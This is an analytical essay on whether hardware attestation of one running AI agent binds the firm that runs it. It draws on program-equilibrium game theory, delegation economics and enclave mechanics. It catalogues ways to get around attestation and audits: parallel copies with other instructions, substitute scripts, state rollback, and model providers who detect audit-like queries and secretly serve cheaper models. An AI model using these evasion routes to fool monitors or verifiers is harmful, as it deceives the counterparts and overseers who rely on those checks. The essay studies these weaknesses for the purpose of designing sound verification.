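# Whether attesting one running program commits a principal who can run other copies

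## What an attestation proves and what a commitment requires

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which program it has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the processor designed so that the machine's operator can stop the code running there but cannot read or alter it. The processor hashes whatever goes into the enclave and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies. Cloud customers use this to check a rented machine before sending it secrets, and the same check can decide whether an AI agent gets access to a tool or whether anyone accepts its results. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations already had such hardware in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

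The technique also seems to make promises believable. Suppose two firms agree to swap datasets and have negotiating agents handle the swap. At noon each will send its file without having seen the other's, and each can send either the real data or junk. Firm A sends firm B a signed proof that firm A's agent is running, inside an enclave, a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates in return. Firm B checks the signature, reads the program and finds nothing wrong with it, but still doesn't know what else firm A may run.

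Firm A is the principal, the party that decides which programs run and that gains or loses from the outcome. Firm B is the counterpart, which must decide whether to rely on the proof. The proof concerns one instance, meaning one running copy of the program with its own memory and state, but Firm A has other computers.

### Programs that read each other

The swap is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Call sending the real file cooperation and sending junk defection, with these payoffs (firm A's first):

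| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Firm A earns more by defecting whatever firm B does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. Firm B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Promising to cooperate does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs.

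In the program game that Tennenholtz (2004) proposed in *Program Equilibrium*, each player submits a program instead of a move. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text as a file. In Tennenholtz's example, the program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 3. If firm A submits anything else, firm B's program defects, which leaves firm A with at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. He also shows that the method can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could secure against opponents trying to minimize that player's payoff, which is 1 in the dataset swap.

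Matching text is brittle because one extra space in one of the programs is enough to break cooperation, as Oesterheld points out in an AXRP interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares four sturdier designs. Three search for mathematical proofs about the opponent's code, such as a proof that the opponent will cooperate. The fourth cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. Within mild limits on their settings, any two of the four cooperate with each other, but none cooperates with the text-matching program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put proof-based programs of this sort on foundations that a computer can check. In *Evaluating LLMs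 in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write the programs themselves, including ones that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it.

So the behaviour of a conditional cooperator is not the weak point. The weak point is an assumption that is easy to read past. Duclaux and colleagues write run(π₁‖π₂) for the action that program π₁ takes when it reads program π₂, and define

outcome(π₁, π₂) = ( run(π₁‖π₂), run(π₂‖π₁) ),  Uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = uᵢ( outcome(π₁, π₂) ),

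where uᵢ is player i's payoff in the original game. The two programs fix every payoff. The formula has no further slot for anything a player does after submitting, which means that the submitted program, and nothing else, makes the move. Tennenholtz saw the gap and stepped over it openly. His paper notes that the computer which runs the programs need not have the authority to carry out their decisions, and assumes that the moves they select happen anyway. That is fine for a theorem. For firm B it is most of the problem, because firm A's program can output "cooperate" while the junk file leaves from a different server.

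The older literature on commitment devices rests on the same assumption. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, trace to Thomas Schelling the idea that a player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions has committed to those instructions. Their example is a divorce with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each spouse can act in person, hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible one, who cooperates only when facing another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is the best choice whatever the other spouse does, so the couple cooperates. But in this model each spouse either hires a lawyer or acts in person. Because the instructions are irreversible, a spouse by definition cannot hire the flexible lawyer, show the contract to the other side, and then be aggressive in person.

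### From loaded code to a signed quote

To play a program game in practice, firm B needs to know which program firm A has submitted, and that program has to make firm A's move. Attestation addresses the first requirement. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. Here firm A's machine is the attester, and firm B is both the verifier and the relying party. The details vary between chips, but the sequence is much the same.

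1. Ordinary software on firm A's machine, which nobody has to trust, creates the enclave and copies the program in. On Intel's SGX, as Gregor, Krahn and colleagues (2023) describe in *SinClave*, separate processor instructions create the enclave, add each 4 kB page of code and data, and finally close the enclave to changes from outside.
2. The processor updates a running hash as the pages go in. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain the version that AMD uses for whole virtual machines. Each new hash covers the previous hash, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in another order, gives a different final value. This value is the measurement.
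3. Firm B picks an unpredictable random number, a nonce, and sends it to the running program.
4. The program passes the nonce to the processor along with any other data it wants in the signed statement. AMD allows 64 bytes, so programs usually supply a hash of something longer. A common choice is the hash of a public key whose private half the program has just generated, which lets firm B confirm that an encrypted connection ends inside the enclave.
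5. The hardware signs the measurement and the supplied data together. On AMD chips the signing key normally derives from secrets fused into the silicon. The signed statement is the attestation, or quote.
6. Firm B follows the certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer, verifies the signature, looks for its own nonce, and compares the measurement with the value it expected.

To make that last comparison, firm B needs the source code, because a hash does not reveal the program behind it. Firm B can then compute the expected measurement, but only if building the program twice gives identical bytes. A timestamp embedded in the binary is enough to make the measurements differ.

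All of this assumes sound hardware, but hardware has failed. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used only software to extract the root signing secret from one generation of AMD chips, which is enough to forge quotes on the affected chips. The problem between firm A and firm B remains even when every chip works as designed.

A valid quote may also leave out part of the program. In a typical AMD launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial files and the starting state of the processor, but not disks that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads. Similarly, Gregor and colleagues note that under the SCONE framework for SGX, an enclave built around a given Python interpreter has the same measurement whichever script it loads. If firm A keeps its agent's model weights or instructions in a file outside the measurement, the quote establishes little about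 the agent unless the measured code checks that file against a fixed hash. A matching measurement also identifies the code without showing how it behaves. To learn that, firm B still has to read the source or have its own program prove things about it.

Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, reduce the procedure to a small formal model. Installing a program creates an enclave with a fresh random identifier. Each time the owner resumes that enclave with some input, the processor returns the output and a signature over the session, the identifier, the program and the output. In this model, firm B could obtain a signed "cooperate" and know that this program, in this instance, produced it, which is more than proof that the program was loaded. But the owner may install the program as often as it likes, and the signed data does not show how many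 other installations exist.

### What the nonce makes fresh

Without a nonce, firm A could replay a quote from last month. Timestamps would also prevent such a replay, but Birkholz and colleagues observe that many enclaves have no clock of their own and cannot trust the one outside. Nonces are still the common method, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026).

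A nonce proves only that the hardware produced the signature after firm B produced the number. The contents of the quote can be much older. Suppose firm B sends its nonce at 11:58 and has a valid quote two seconds later. The signature is at most two seconds old, but the measurement dates from the launch of the enclave, perhaps three weeks ago, and doesn't reflect anything that has happened to the instance since. If an attacker had exploited a bug in the agent last Tuesday, the measurement would be the same.

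Fresh evidence also does not establish the attester's future state. Birkholz and colleagues explain that the state can always change immediately after the attester produces the evidence, so a verifier can only shorten the interval to one it will tolerate. If Firm B demanded a new quote every ten seconds until noon, it would know a good deal about when that instance was running but still nothing about which machine will send the file.

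Some newer systems attest conduct as well as code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system that attests whether the observed actions of an AI agent on a high-performance computing cluster stay within constraints derived from the agent's authorised job. This partly covers the period between launch and the present, but only for the agent under observation.

An enclave loses its contents when it stops, so a program that needs data after a restart has to store it elsewhere. The solution is sealing, which *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists among the four core security properties of a trusted execution environment. The enclave encrypts its data under a key that the processor releases only to an enclave with the right identity, and writes the result to an ordinary disk. The operator cannot read this sealed state or edit it undetected, but it holds the saved files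 and chooses which one the program gets back on a restart. The launch measurement does not cover sealed state, so two instances with identical measurements can hold quite different records of past events.

### Mutual recognition without a third party

So far only firm A has proved anything, but a program game needs evidence from both firms. Each firm's program must contain the measurement it expects from the other's program, which creates a circular dependency. Inserting B's measurement into A's program changes A's measurement, so B's program must be updated, which changes B's measurement, and so on without end.

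If both firms run the same image, the circularity disappears, because each instance can expect its peer's measurement to match its own. This is Tennenholtz's text-matching program with hashes in place of texts. It is just as rigid, and every image has to include the code for every role. A trusted third party could also supply the expected values, but then both firms would depend on it.

Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, removes the circle for two different programs. Write φₑ for the function that a program with source code e computes. Kleene's theorem states that for any computable behaviour f which takes a source code as an extra input, some program e satisfies φₑ(x) = f(e, x). In other words, a program can use its own complete source without anyone having pasted that source into it. The version for two programs gives a pair a and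 b with

φₐ(x) = f(a, b, x) and φ_b(x) = g(a, b, x),

so that each can use the other's source as well as its own. The construction is concrete. Both programs carry the same block of data, which holds templates for the pair, and a short routine that rebuilds either program's exact source from that block. (Programs that print their own source, known as quines, use the same trick.) Neither source contains a hash of the other, so nothing has to chase anything.

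At run time, A's program rebuilds B's source, compiles it if necessary, and computes B's expected measurement. It then sends B a nonce, receives a quote, and accepts B only if the measurement in the quote matches. B's program does the same for A. In a demonstration on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, rebuilding a small peer and deriving its measurement took just under seven seconds, but the programs did not exchange quotes. A separate demonstration with Python scripts did exchange them, but on software emulators without a hardware root of trust. Both firms must still trust the hardware maker, as with one-way attestation.

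This is close to ideal for the theory of program games. Each program has the other's full source, as Tennenholtz's model requires, plus hardware evidence that the other started from that source. Each can also confirm from the rebuilt text that the other will check it. But the only unknowns in Imamura's equations are a and b, and the equations do not include the firm that launched a.

### Snapshot and commitment

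A snapshot is evidence about one instance at one time and carries no information about other instances or later times. A commitment is a restriction on the principal's later choices that the counterpart can observe and the principal cannot easily undo. A quote is a snapshot, even if the nonce is fresh and firm B has read the code carefully. It would be part of a commitment only if something else tied firm A's move to the attested instance.

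More transparency does not bind a principal to the program it attests. Duclaux and colleagues find that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rises as each program learns more about its opponent, but in their model the submitted program always makes the move. Without that condition, even perfect transparency achieves nothing by itself. Once firm B's program has read firm A's and decided to cooperate, firm A earns 5 by sending junk from another machine and only 3 by letting its agent proceed.

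The payoffs also determine how confident firm B must be that the attested program will make firm A's move. Let q be the probability firm B assigns to this, and suppose that firm A defects whenever the program does not make its move. If firm B submits a conditional cooperator, its expected payoff is 3q. If it simply defects, it gets 1 either way, since the attested program answers defection with defection. Firm B therefore does better by relying on the quote when q is above one third. That threshold is low, though a firm with more to lose than a dataset would face a higher one. But firm B cannot determine q from the quote, because q depends on whether firm A can send the file from another server, start a second instance with different instructions, or switch the enclave off at 11:59, and the processor measured none of these.

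## How a principal can act through something other than the attested instance

Firm B's doubts come down to an argument with three premises.

1. A quote identifies the program that one enclave held when it launched.
2. Firm A can run other programs.
3. Firm B's payoff depends on what firm A does, whichever program, machine or employee does it.

The conclusion is that the quote alone gives firm B no reason to expect the real file at noon.

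Strictly, the premises show only that firm A could bypass its attested agent. Its motive is the higher payoff, 5 for junk against 3 for the real file. The attestation quote doesn't separate honest firms from dishonest ones, because a firm planning to cheat would pay for one as readily as an honest firm. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran AI agents in an Amazon enclave on a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, and each quote took about a tenth of a second to produce.

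### Five ways around the attested program

In each of these cases firm B has checked a valid quote and the hardware works as designed.

- Firm A runs a parallel copy with other instructions. It launches the same image twice, and because the instruction file lies outside the measurement, both copies have the same one. The copy that firm B never contacted has orders to send junk, and that copy makes the noon transfer.
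- A substitute makes the decisive move. A ten-line script on an ordinary server uploads junk at noon, while the attested agent writes "cooperate" to a log that nobody reads.
- Firm A restores an old state. Suppose the firms swap in halves. Firm B's first half arrives at 11:50 and the agent records that it owes a half in return. Firm A then restarts the agent from a state saved at 11:45. The program is the same as before, but it has no record of the debt.
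- Firm A replaces the code or the keys later. If the firms have agreed to swap every month, January's quote is accurate about January. In March firm A installs a new version, or hands the agent's account to a different program.
- Firm A shuts the agent down before it performs. An operator turns the machine off at 11:59. Firm B's file leaves at noon and nothing comes back, which is as bad for firm B as junk.

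The parallel copy and the substitute leave the attested instance alone, so firm B could inspect that instance thoroughly and find nothing wrong. Economists have encountered the same problem with human delegates, whom a principal can also secretly replace. The other three methods interfere with the instance itself, but only after firm B has its quote.

### What this does to firm B's estimate

Firm B needs q, the probability that the attested instance makes firm A's move, to be at least one third.

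Suppose first that firm B cannot detect a substitution. Firm A then earns 3 by running the attested program and 5 by substituting another, so it substitutes. Firm B can predict this, so q falls to 0, firm B defects, and both firms earn 1, as they would have without attestation. This assumes that firm A cares only about the payoffs in the table. If firm B believed that at least a third of firms would honour their attested program out of scruple or habit, it should still cooperate. But that belief would come from experience with firms, and firm B would learn from the quote only which program those firms would honour.

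Now suppose that firm B notices a substitution before noon with probability d, and responds by sending junk. Substituting earns firm A 5 when firm B misses it and 1 when firm B catches it:

5(1 − d) + 1·d = 5 − 4d.

Firm A earns 3 by honouring the program, so it does at least as well by honouring it when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, that is, when d ≥ 1/2. When d is above 1/2, firm A prefers to let its agent act, and firm B can set q to 1.

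The threshold moves with the temptation. Write T for the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. The condition becomes

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If firm A got 11 instead of 5 for sending junk, firm B would have to catch at least four substitutions in five. False alarms also raise the threshold. If firm B wrongly suspects an honest firm A with probability f and sends junk in exchange for the real file, firm A gets 0 in those cases. Honouring the program is then worth only 3(1 − f) on average, so the detection rate d must be at least (2 + 3f)/4. When f is 0.2, that minimum is 0.65.

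Only detection before noon counts towards d. If firm B opens the file at 12:01 and finds junk, its own data has already gone. Late discovery deters firm A only if firm A still has something to lose, such as a deposit or next month's business.

A very similar calculation appears in work on why people cooperate in experiments when defecting would pay them more. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, suggest that people expect others to see through them, so someone who decides to defect in a prisoner's dilemma may fear that the other player will sense the guilt. In the 2014 version, a player who abandons cooperation expects another player to notice with probability α and respond with the Nash equilibrium strategy, which is defection in the dataset swap. So α plays the role of d, and the threshold is again one half. That belief might be reasonable when people meet face to face,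 but a script on a second server gives no sign of guilt, so firm B would have to get its d from some kind of monitoring.

### Whether anyone would notice

The market for access to language models gives some idea of how hard that is. Customers pay for a particular model but see only the answers, so they have to trust the provider about which model produced them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could evade checks and tests whether customers could still catch it. The provider might send only a fraction of queries to a cheaper model. It might also watch for queries that look like an audit, answer those with the genuine model, and answer the rest with the cheaper one. Firm A does the same thing when it shows firm B an attested agent and sends the file from somewhere else.

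The tests did badly. Classifiers trying to tell a model's text from that of a quantized version, meaning the same model stored at lower numerical precision to save money, were right about half the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers had reached about 98% when telling quite different models apart. Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares whole distributions of answers. On smaller models its power, the share of real substitutions it catches, stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when the substitute answered every query. Substituting in the dataset swap would earn firm A 4.2 with d at 0.2, and 4.8 with d at 0.05.

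A quantized copy is hard to detect because it is nearly the same model. But those tests drew on many answers, whereas firm B gets only one file, and gets it too late. Output audits do not seem to have become much more robust since then. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes them as often offering limited robustness against realistic substitution.

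There is evidence that this happens in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell indirect access to proprietary models, and directly audited 24 endpoints from three of them. Some of these endpoints carried one model's name, but their outputs had fingerprints consistent with another model.

### When the quote covers the output

Premise 1 understates what a quote can contain. In Jin and colleagues' system, the enclave loads and measures a wrapper program containing an open-source guardrail, which screens what an agent receives and produces. The developer then adds a private agent, which the measurement does not cover. For each request, the wrapper obtains a fresh quote that includes a hash of the request and the response, so the user can confirm that this answer went through the guardrail. When the researchers altered responses afterwards, verification failed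 in all 100 trials.

For a user who only wants a screened answer, this is nearly enough. The user can throw away any answer that arrives without a valid quote, and the developer can run a hundred unguarded copies elsewhere without affecting the answer in hand. Premise 3 fails here, because the user's payoff depends on one output and the quote covers that output. The same would go for a customer who bought answers from an attested model. (The protection has limits of its own. Jin and colleagues warn that an unmeasured agent able to run commands inside the enclave might get around the guardrail, and that a developer can study the public guardrail and learn to fool it.)

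Firm B could require the dataset to arrive with a quote of this kind, which would prevent firm A from passing off a script's junk as the agent's work. But both firms send their files at noon, so firm B would discover a missing quote only after sending its own file. If firm B waited for firm A's file first, firm A would face the same risk. A signed "cooperate" sent at 11:58 doesn't solve this, because firm A can still ignore it.

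Other designs check more of the agent but less often. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an architecture for agents that work across organisations, a monitor compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions just before the model runs. A copy with different instructions would fail this check. In the simulation, however, the monitor runs the check only once, when a request first enters the network of participating organisations, and does not check agents that the request reaches later. Firm A could therefore avoid the check by having a substitute take over at one of those later stages.

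*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points to an advantage of attestation over zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof can establish a property of some code without revealing the code, but the person checking it can't tell whether the agent at the other end is running that code. Attestation ties the guarantee to a live instance. However, it covers only that instance, and the dataset swap also depends on the principal's other instances.

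### Copies that cannot make the move

Premise 2 is hard to deny outright, because firm A has other computers and no attestation quote lists them. Monitoring can partly address this. The system in *Attestation is All You Need* looks for correlations among agents on the same computing cluster, which might expose two copies working together there, but it would not detect a copy in another building.

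A better reply is that a principal can run a program without being able to act through it. Suppose firm A promises not to spend more than an agreed sum from a shared account, and only the attested agent holds the key to that account. Firm A can run a thousand other programs, but none of them can overspend. Premise 2 is still true, but the argument fails because it requires other programs that can make the relevant move. Whether firm B can ever be sure that nobody else has the key is a separate question.

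An exclusive key works for the shared account because breaking the promise requires the key. In the dataset swap, firm A can break its promise without the key, simply by failing to deliver. If firm B accepts only files signed by the attested agent, firm A's script can't produce an acceptable file, but it can still send unsigned junk, and firm A still ends up with firm B's real data. An exclusive key can stop other copies from doing things that require it, but it can't make the attested copy act or stop firm A from turning that copy off.

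### Games played inside an arena

The reply to premise 3 is that the game may take place in an arena, a setting where only the submitted program's output counts. Tennenholtz's shared computer is an arena by assumption, and much of the theory makes the same assumption in its definitions. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) defines an absolute commitment as one that is irrevocable and can depend on what other players have committed to. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* gives machine-checked proofs of how nine programs behave when they play one another. Firm B can learn a great deal from these results about play inside an arena, but it also needs to know whether it is in one.

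Arenas can be built, at least for limited purposes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a program called the Airlock, which runs an agent in a sandbox and controls everything the agent can do to the outside world. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. Before work starts, both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock's software, and they bind the contract to the running instance. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and a 300-euro fee. To book or send anything, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof before acting. Once the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa granted, it can collect the fee without further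 approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out, the family gets its money back.

The family attests the arena here and doesn't need to know what the agency's agent is. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every agent, including a hostile one, given several assumptions about the system around the agent. One assumption, isolation, is that the agent and every process that runs for it affect the world only through calls that the Airlock selects. Without isolation, the guarantee can fail. For example, an agent with its own access to a mailbox could delete or send messages while an approved call was reading the mailbox, and the proof for that call might not cover the agent's changes.

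Isolation confines the agent, but firm B is worried about the principal. The travel agency has staff and other servers outside the sandbox. Ciliberto and colleagues state explicitly that cutting off the agent's direct access does nothing to restrict other parties. They address this with custody, which puts the resource itself behind the check. The agency can start twenty more agents, but none of them can collect the 300 euros, because the Airlock has the money. The agency could also start a second Airlock, but it would hold no money.

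Applied to the dataset swap, this would mean that both firms deposit their files before noon and the Airlock releases both or neither. Junk sent from another server would then be a nuisance and nothing more. If someone switched the machine off at 11:59, neither firm would get anything, so firm B would lose the trade but keep its data. Some gaps would remain:

- Firm A could deposit junk in the first place, so the contract would need a test that tells real data from junk.
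- Whoever hosts the Airlock might cut the connection after one file has left and before the other has. The theorems guarantee that the Airlock starts a settlement only when the contract allows it, and do not guarantee that the transfer completes.
- An old saved state of the Airlock might revive a budget that the agent had already spent, unless something protects its records.

An arena also needs an operator, which may have interests of its own. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) defines a commitment as enforcement that can change players' incentives when they know about it. An arena can meet that definition and still be open to abuse by its operator. On a blockchain, which is an arena with a great deal of money in it, the party that orders transactions can see what other players' programs are about to do, simulate the result, and insert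 its own transaction just before or after theirs. Similarly, a mediator that vouches for what each agent is running could take bribes to lie, since no single agent could prove the cheating.

Sun and colleagues distinguish devices that enforce a commitment by cryptography from "optimistic" ones that watch for violations and punish them. Most real deployments are optimistic, and the calculation of d applies to them. They do poorly when a rare violation brings a very large gain, as the formula predicts. If cheating paid firm A 101, firm B would have to catch 98% of attempts.

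### The Lean-Verified Handshake

Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows how much can depend on the arena. Each agent makes a binding attestation of either Cooperate or Defect to a wrapper. Ondras proves, in the proof language Lean, that if all agents go through the wrapper, attesting Cooperate is never worse than attesting Defect and is sometimes better. Mutual cooperation is then the only Nash equilibrium for which no other outcome is better for everyone. The theorem covers games with two or more players if the payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt.

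The important difference between a stag hunt and the dataset swap is that in a stag hunt, each firm prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Suppose the firms are building a joint product that needs both datasets. If both send real data, they earn 4 each. If only one sends junk, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. If both send junk, they earn 2 each. Mutual suspicion can still lead them to defect, because a firm that thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect expects 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting.

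Ondras's proof relies on an oracle that reports the agents' attestations, and the theorem explicitly assumes that the oracle is truthful. A companion paper, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, states the development's single trust assumption, which is that an external attestation faithfully reflects intent. A quote would be weak evidence for this assumption, since the processor measures code, and firm A's intentions can change after the measurement. Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation would fit in.

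The requirement that every agent go through the wrapper matters even more, and how much it matters depends on the game. Suppose a wrapper makes both agents cooperate if both have attested Cooperate, and makes both defect otherwise. In the stag hunt, attesting Cooperate earns a firm 4 or 2, depending on the other firm, and attesting Defect always earns 2. The same wrapper would also work for the original dataset swap, where attesting Cooperate earns 3 or 1 and attesting Defect always earns 1. The games differ when firm A can send its file from a server that the wrapper doesn't control. In the stag hunt, if firm A expects firm B to cooperate, it earns 4 by staying with the wrapper and 3 by going around it, so it stays. It would leave if it thought firm B would go around the wrapper too, since staying would then earn 0 and leaving 2. In the dataset swap, if firm A expects firm B to cooperate,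 it earns 3 by staying and 5 by leaving, so firm B needs something that stops firm A from using the other server.

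## What the economics of delegation says about agents replaced in secret

Economists studied this problem with human delegates long before hardware attestation existed. A firm sends a lawyer, manager or sales agent to play a game in its place and shows the other side the agent's contract. The firm may then rewrite the contract or send someone else.

### Instructions that the other side can see

The basic case for sending a delegate comes from Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves nothing, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can either accept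 $16,000 or keep the house.

An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling's buyer might be an agent whom a board of directors has authorised to pay at most $16,000, when the directors cannot meet again for months. Or a principal might send an offer by a messenger who will be too far away to receive new orders before the deadline. In both cases the instructions are very hard to change, and the other side can see both the instructions and that they are hard to change.

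Schelling also saw that the seller can undo such an arrangement by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party has reason to accept, since it collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The bet therefore binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

Attestation does very well on visibility. If firm A, the principal in the dataset swap, attests its agent, firm B can read the agent's source code, which tells it more than a letter of authority tells a seller. Attestation can do fairly well on inflexibility too, since a program that accepts no new orders after launch is much like a messenger who can't be reached. But Schelling assumes that the board has sent only one buyer. If the board could quietly send another agent with authority to pay $19,000, the seller would hold out for that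 agent.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) models players who hire agents to play a game for them. The contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The paper shows that suitable contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if every player's plan would still make sense at any point the game might reach. The main illustration is a pair of competing firms that choose how much to produce.

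That result is stronger in one respect than Tennenholtz's result on programs that read each other, since his cooperative equilibrium coexists with one in which both programs always defect. But both results assume that the agent whose contract everyone has read is the agent who plays.

### Contracts that stay private

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can commit a principal when outsiders cannot see it. He concluded that hiring agents under such contracts leaves the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged, provided everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

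Firm B cannot react to a contract it cannot see, so firm A has to treat firm B's move as given. Firm A's best contract makes its agent play the best reply to that move, which is what firm A would have played in person. Firm B reasons in the same way, so the two agents' moves are best replies to each other and form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The dataset swap has only one such equilibrium, in which both firms send junk.

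A quote lets firm B read the instructions of the delegate it has seen, which moves firm A from Katz's setting to that of Fershtman and colleagues, but only for that delegate. The ten-line script on firm A's other server is also a delegate, and its instructions are as private as any contract in Katz's model, so the prediction is again junk on both sides.

Katz did not think the two conditions usually hold. When they fail, clauses that a principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk can commit the agent as a side effect. For example, if companies in a trade nearly always pay their sales staff by volume because effort is hard to monitor, a rival can expect aggressive selling without seeing any contract.

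This exception seems narrow for software. A script does not shirk or worry about risk, so firm A has no reason to give it anything but the most profitable instruction. A language model trained to refuse to deceive might be more like the sales staff, because firm B could count on the refusal without seeing the prompt. But this would not protect firm B, because firm A can cheat without using such a model.

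Visibility can also be partial. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation benefits the players even though outsiders do not observe it and the players could have played themselves. The benefit depends partly on the possibility of repetition and on the probability of observation, which plays much the same role as the detection probability d in the dataset swap. It also depends on the type of delegation. Incentive delegation gives the agent a pay scheme tied to results, and instructive delegation gives the agent a strategy to follow. Submitting a program is close to a pure case of instructive delegation.

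### What the act of hiring reveals

Katz's result compares Nash outcomes, and it does not rule out that delegation matters when players move in turn. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) study such games in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, but they let the other player see whether it faces the principal or an agent. The other player still cannot see the agent's contract.

In their example, player 1 offers player 2 either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. If both play in person, player 1 offers $1 and player 2 accepts because $1 is better than nothing. Player 2 would gain from being known to refuse low offers, and could hire an agent under a contract that pays a fee only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. If player 1 could read that contract, player 1 would offer $5.

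With the contract hidden, two kinds of equilibrium exist. In one, player 2 hires nobody and gets $1. In the other, player 2 hires a tough agent, player 1 guesses that the agent is tough, and player 2 gets $5 minus the cost of the agent. Koçkesen and Ok argue for the second. Player 2 could get $1 without an agent, so paying for one who accepts $1 would be pointless, and player 1 should therefore take the presence of an agent as evidence of a tough contract. The argument requires the total cost of hiring to be below $4. It also depends on how people interpret surprises, because player 1 could instead take the unexpected agent for a mistake.

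Firm B cannot use this reasoning to treat firm A's trouble in setting up an enclave as a sign of good faith. The reasoning depends on the hiring being pointless for a player with the wrong contract, but an attestation quote is as useful to a cheat as to an honest firm.

 

Koçkesen and Ok's result also requires the original game to have a second Nash outcome that the delegating player prefers, such as the accepted offer of $5. The dataset swap does not meet this requirement either.

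### Changing the orders afterwards

Even a public contract may not hold if the parties to it can keep talking. Green (1992), in *Commitments with Third Parties*, shows that hiring an agent under an observable, irrevocable contract helps a principal only if the principal can stop communicating with the agent or prevent the agent from communicating with the opponent. If all three can talk freely, they bargain together, and the principal never does better than it would have done without an agent. It may do worse, because the opponent can offer the agent another contract on top of the principal's.

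Measured code can block all input from firm A to its agent after launch, and firm B can confirm this from the source code. Blocking input from firm B is harder because a negotiating agent has to read the other side's messages, and an enclave doesn't stop firm B from persuading the agent to accept a bad deal. But even if firm A can't communicate with its agent, it can still bypass it.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain why renegotiation is so damaging. In their game, player 1 offers player 2 either one or two of three units and keeps the rest. Player 2's agent then accepts or refuses, and refusal leaves everyone with nothing. Without renegotiation, a contract requiring the agent to refuse the low offer would lead player 1 to make the high one. But if player 1 makes the low offer anyway, refusing would forfeit one unit, so player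 2 and the agent replace the contract with one that lets the agent accept, and they share the gain. Player 1 foresees this and makes the low offer, whether or not the original contract was public.

Katz found an exception, which Gerratana and Koçkesen work through. It requires that the principal cannot see player 1's offer. The agent keeps whatever the game pays and owes the principal 2 after accepting, or 0.5 after refusing. After a high offer, the agent nets 0 by accepting and −0.5 by refusing, so it accepts. After a low offer, it nets −1 by accepting and −0.5 by refusing, so it refuses. Both would then gain if the principal let the agent accept and pay 0.75 instead of 2. But the agent cannot prove that the offer was low, so the principal insists on 2 in case the agent is hiding a high offer, and the threat to refuse low offers holds.

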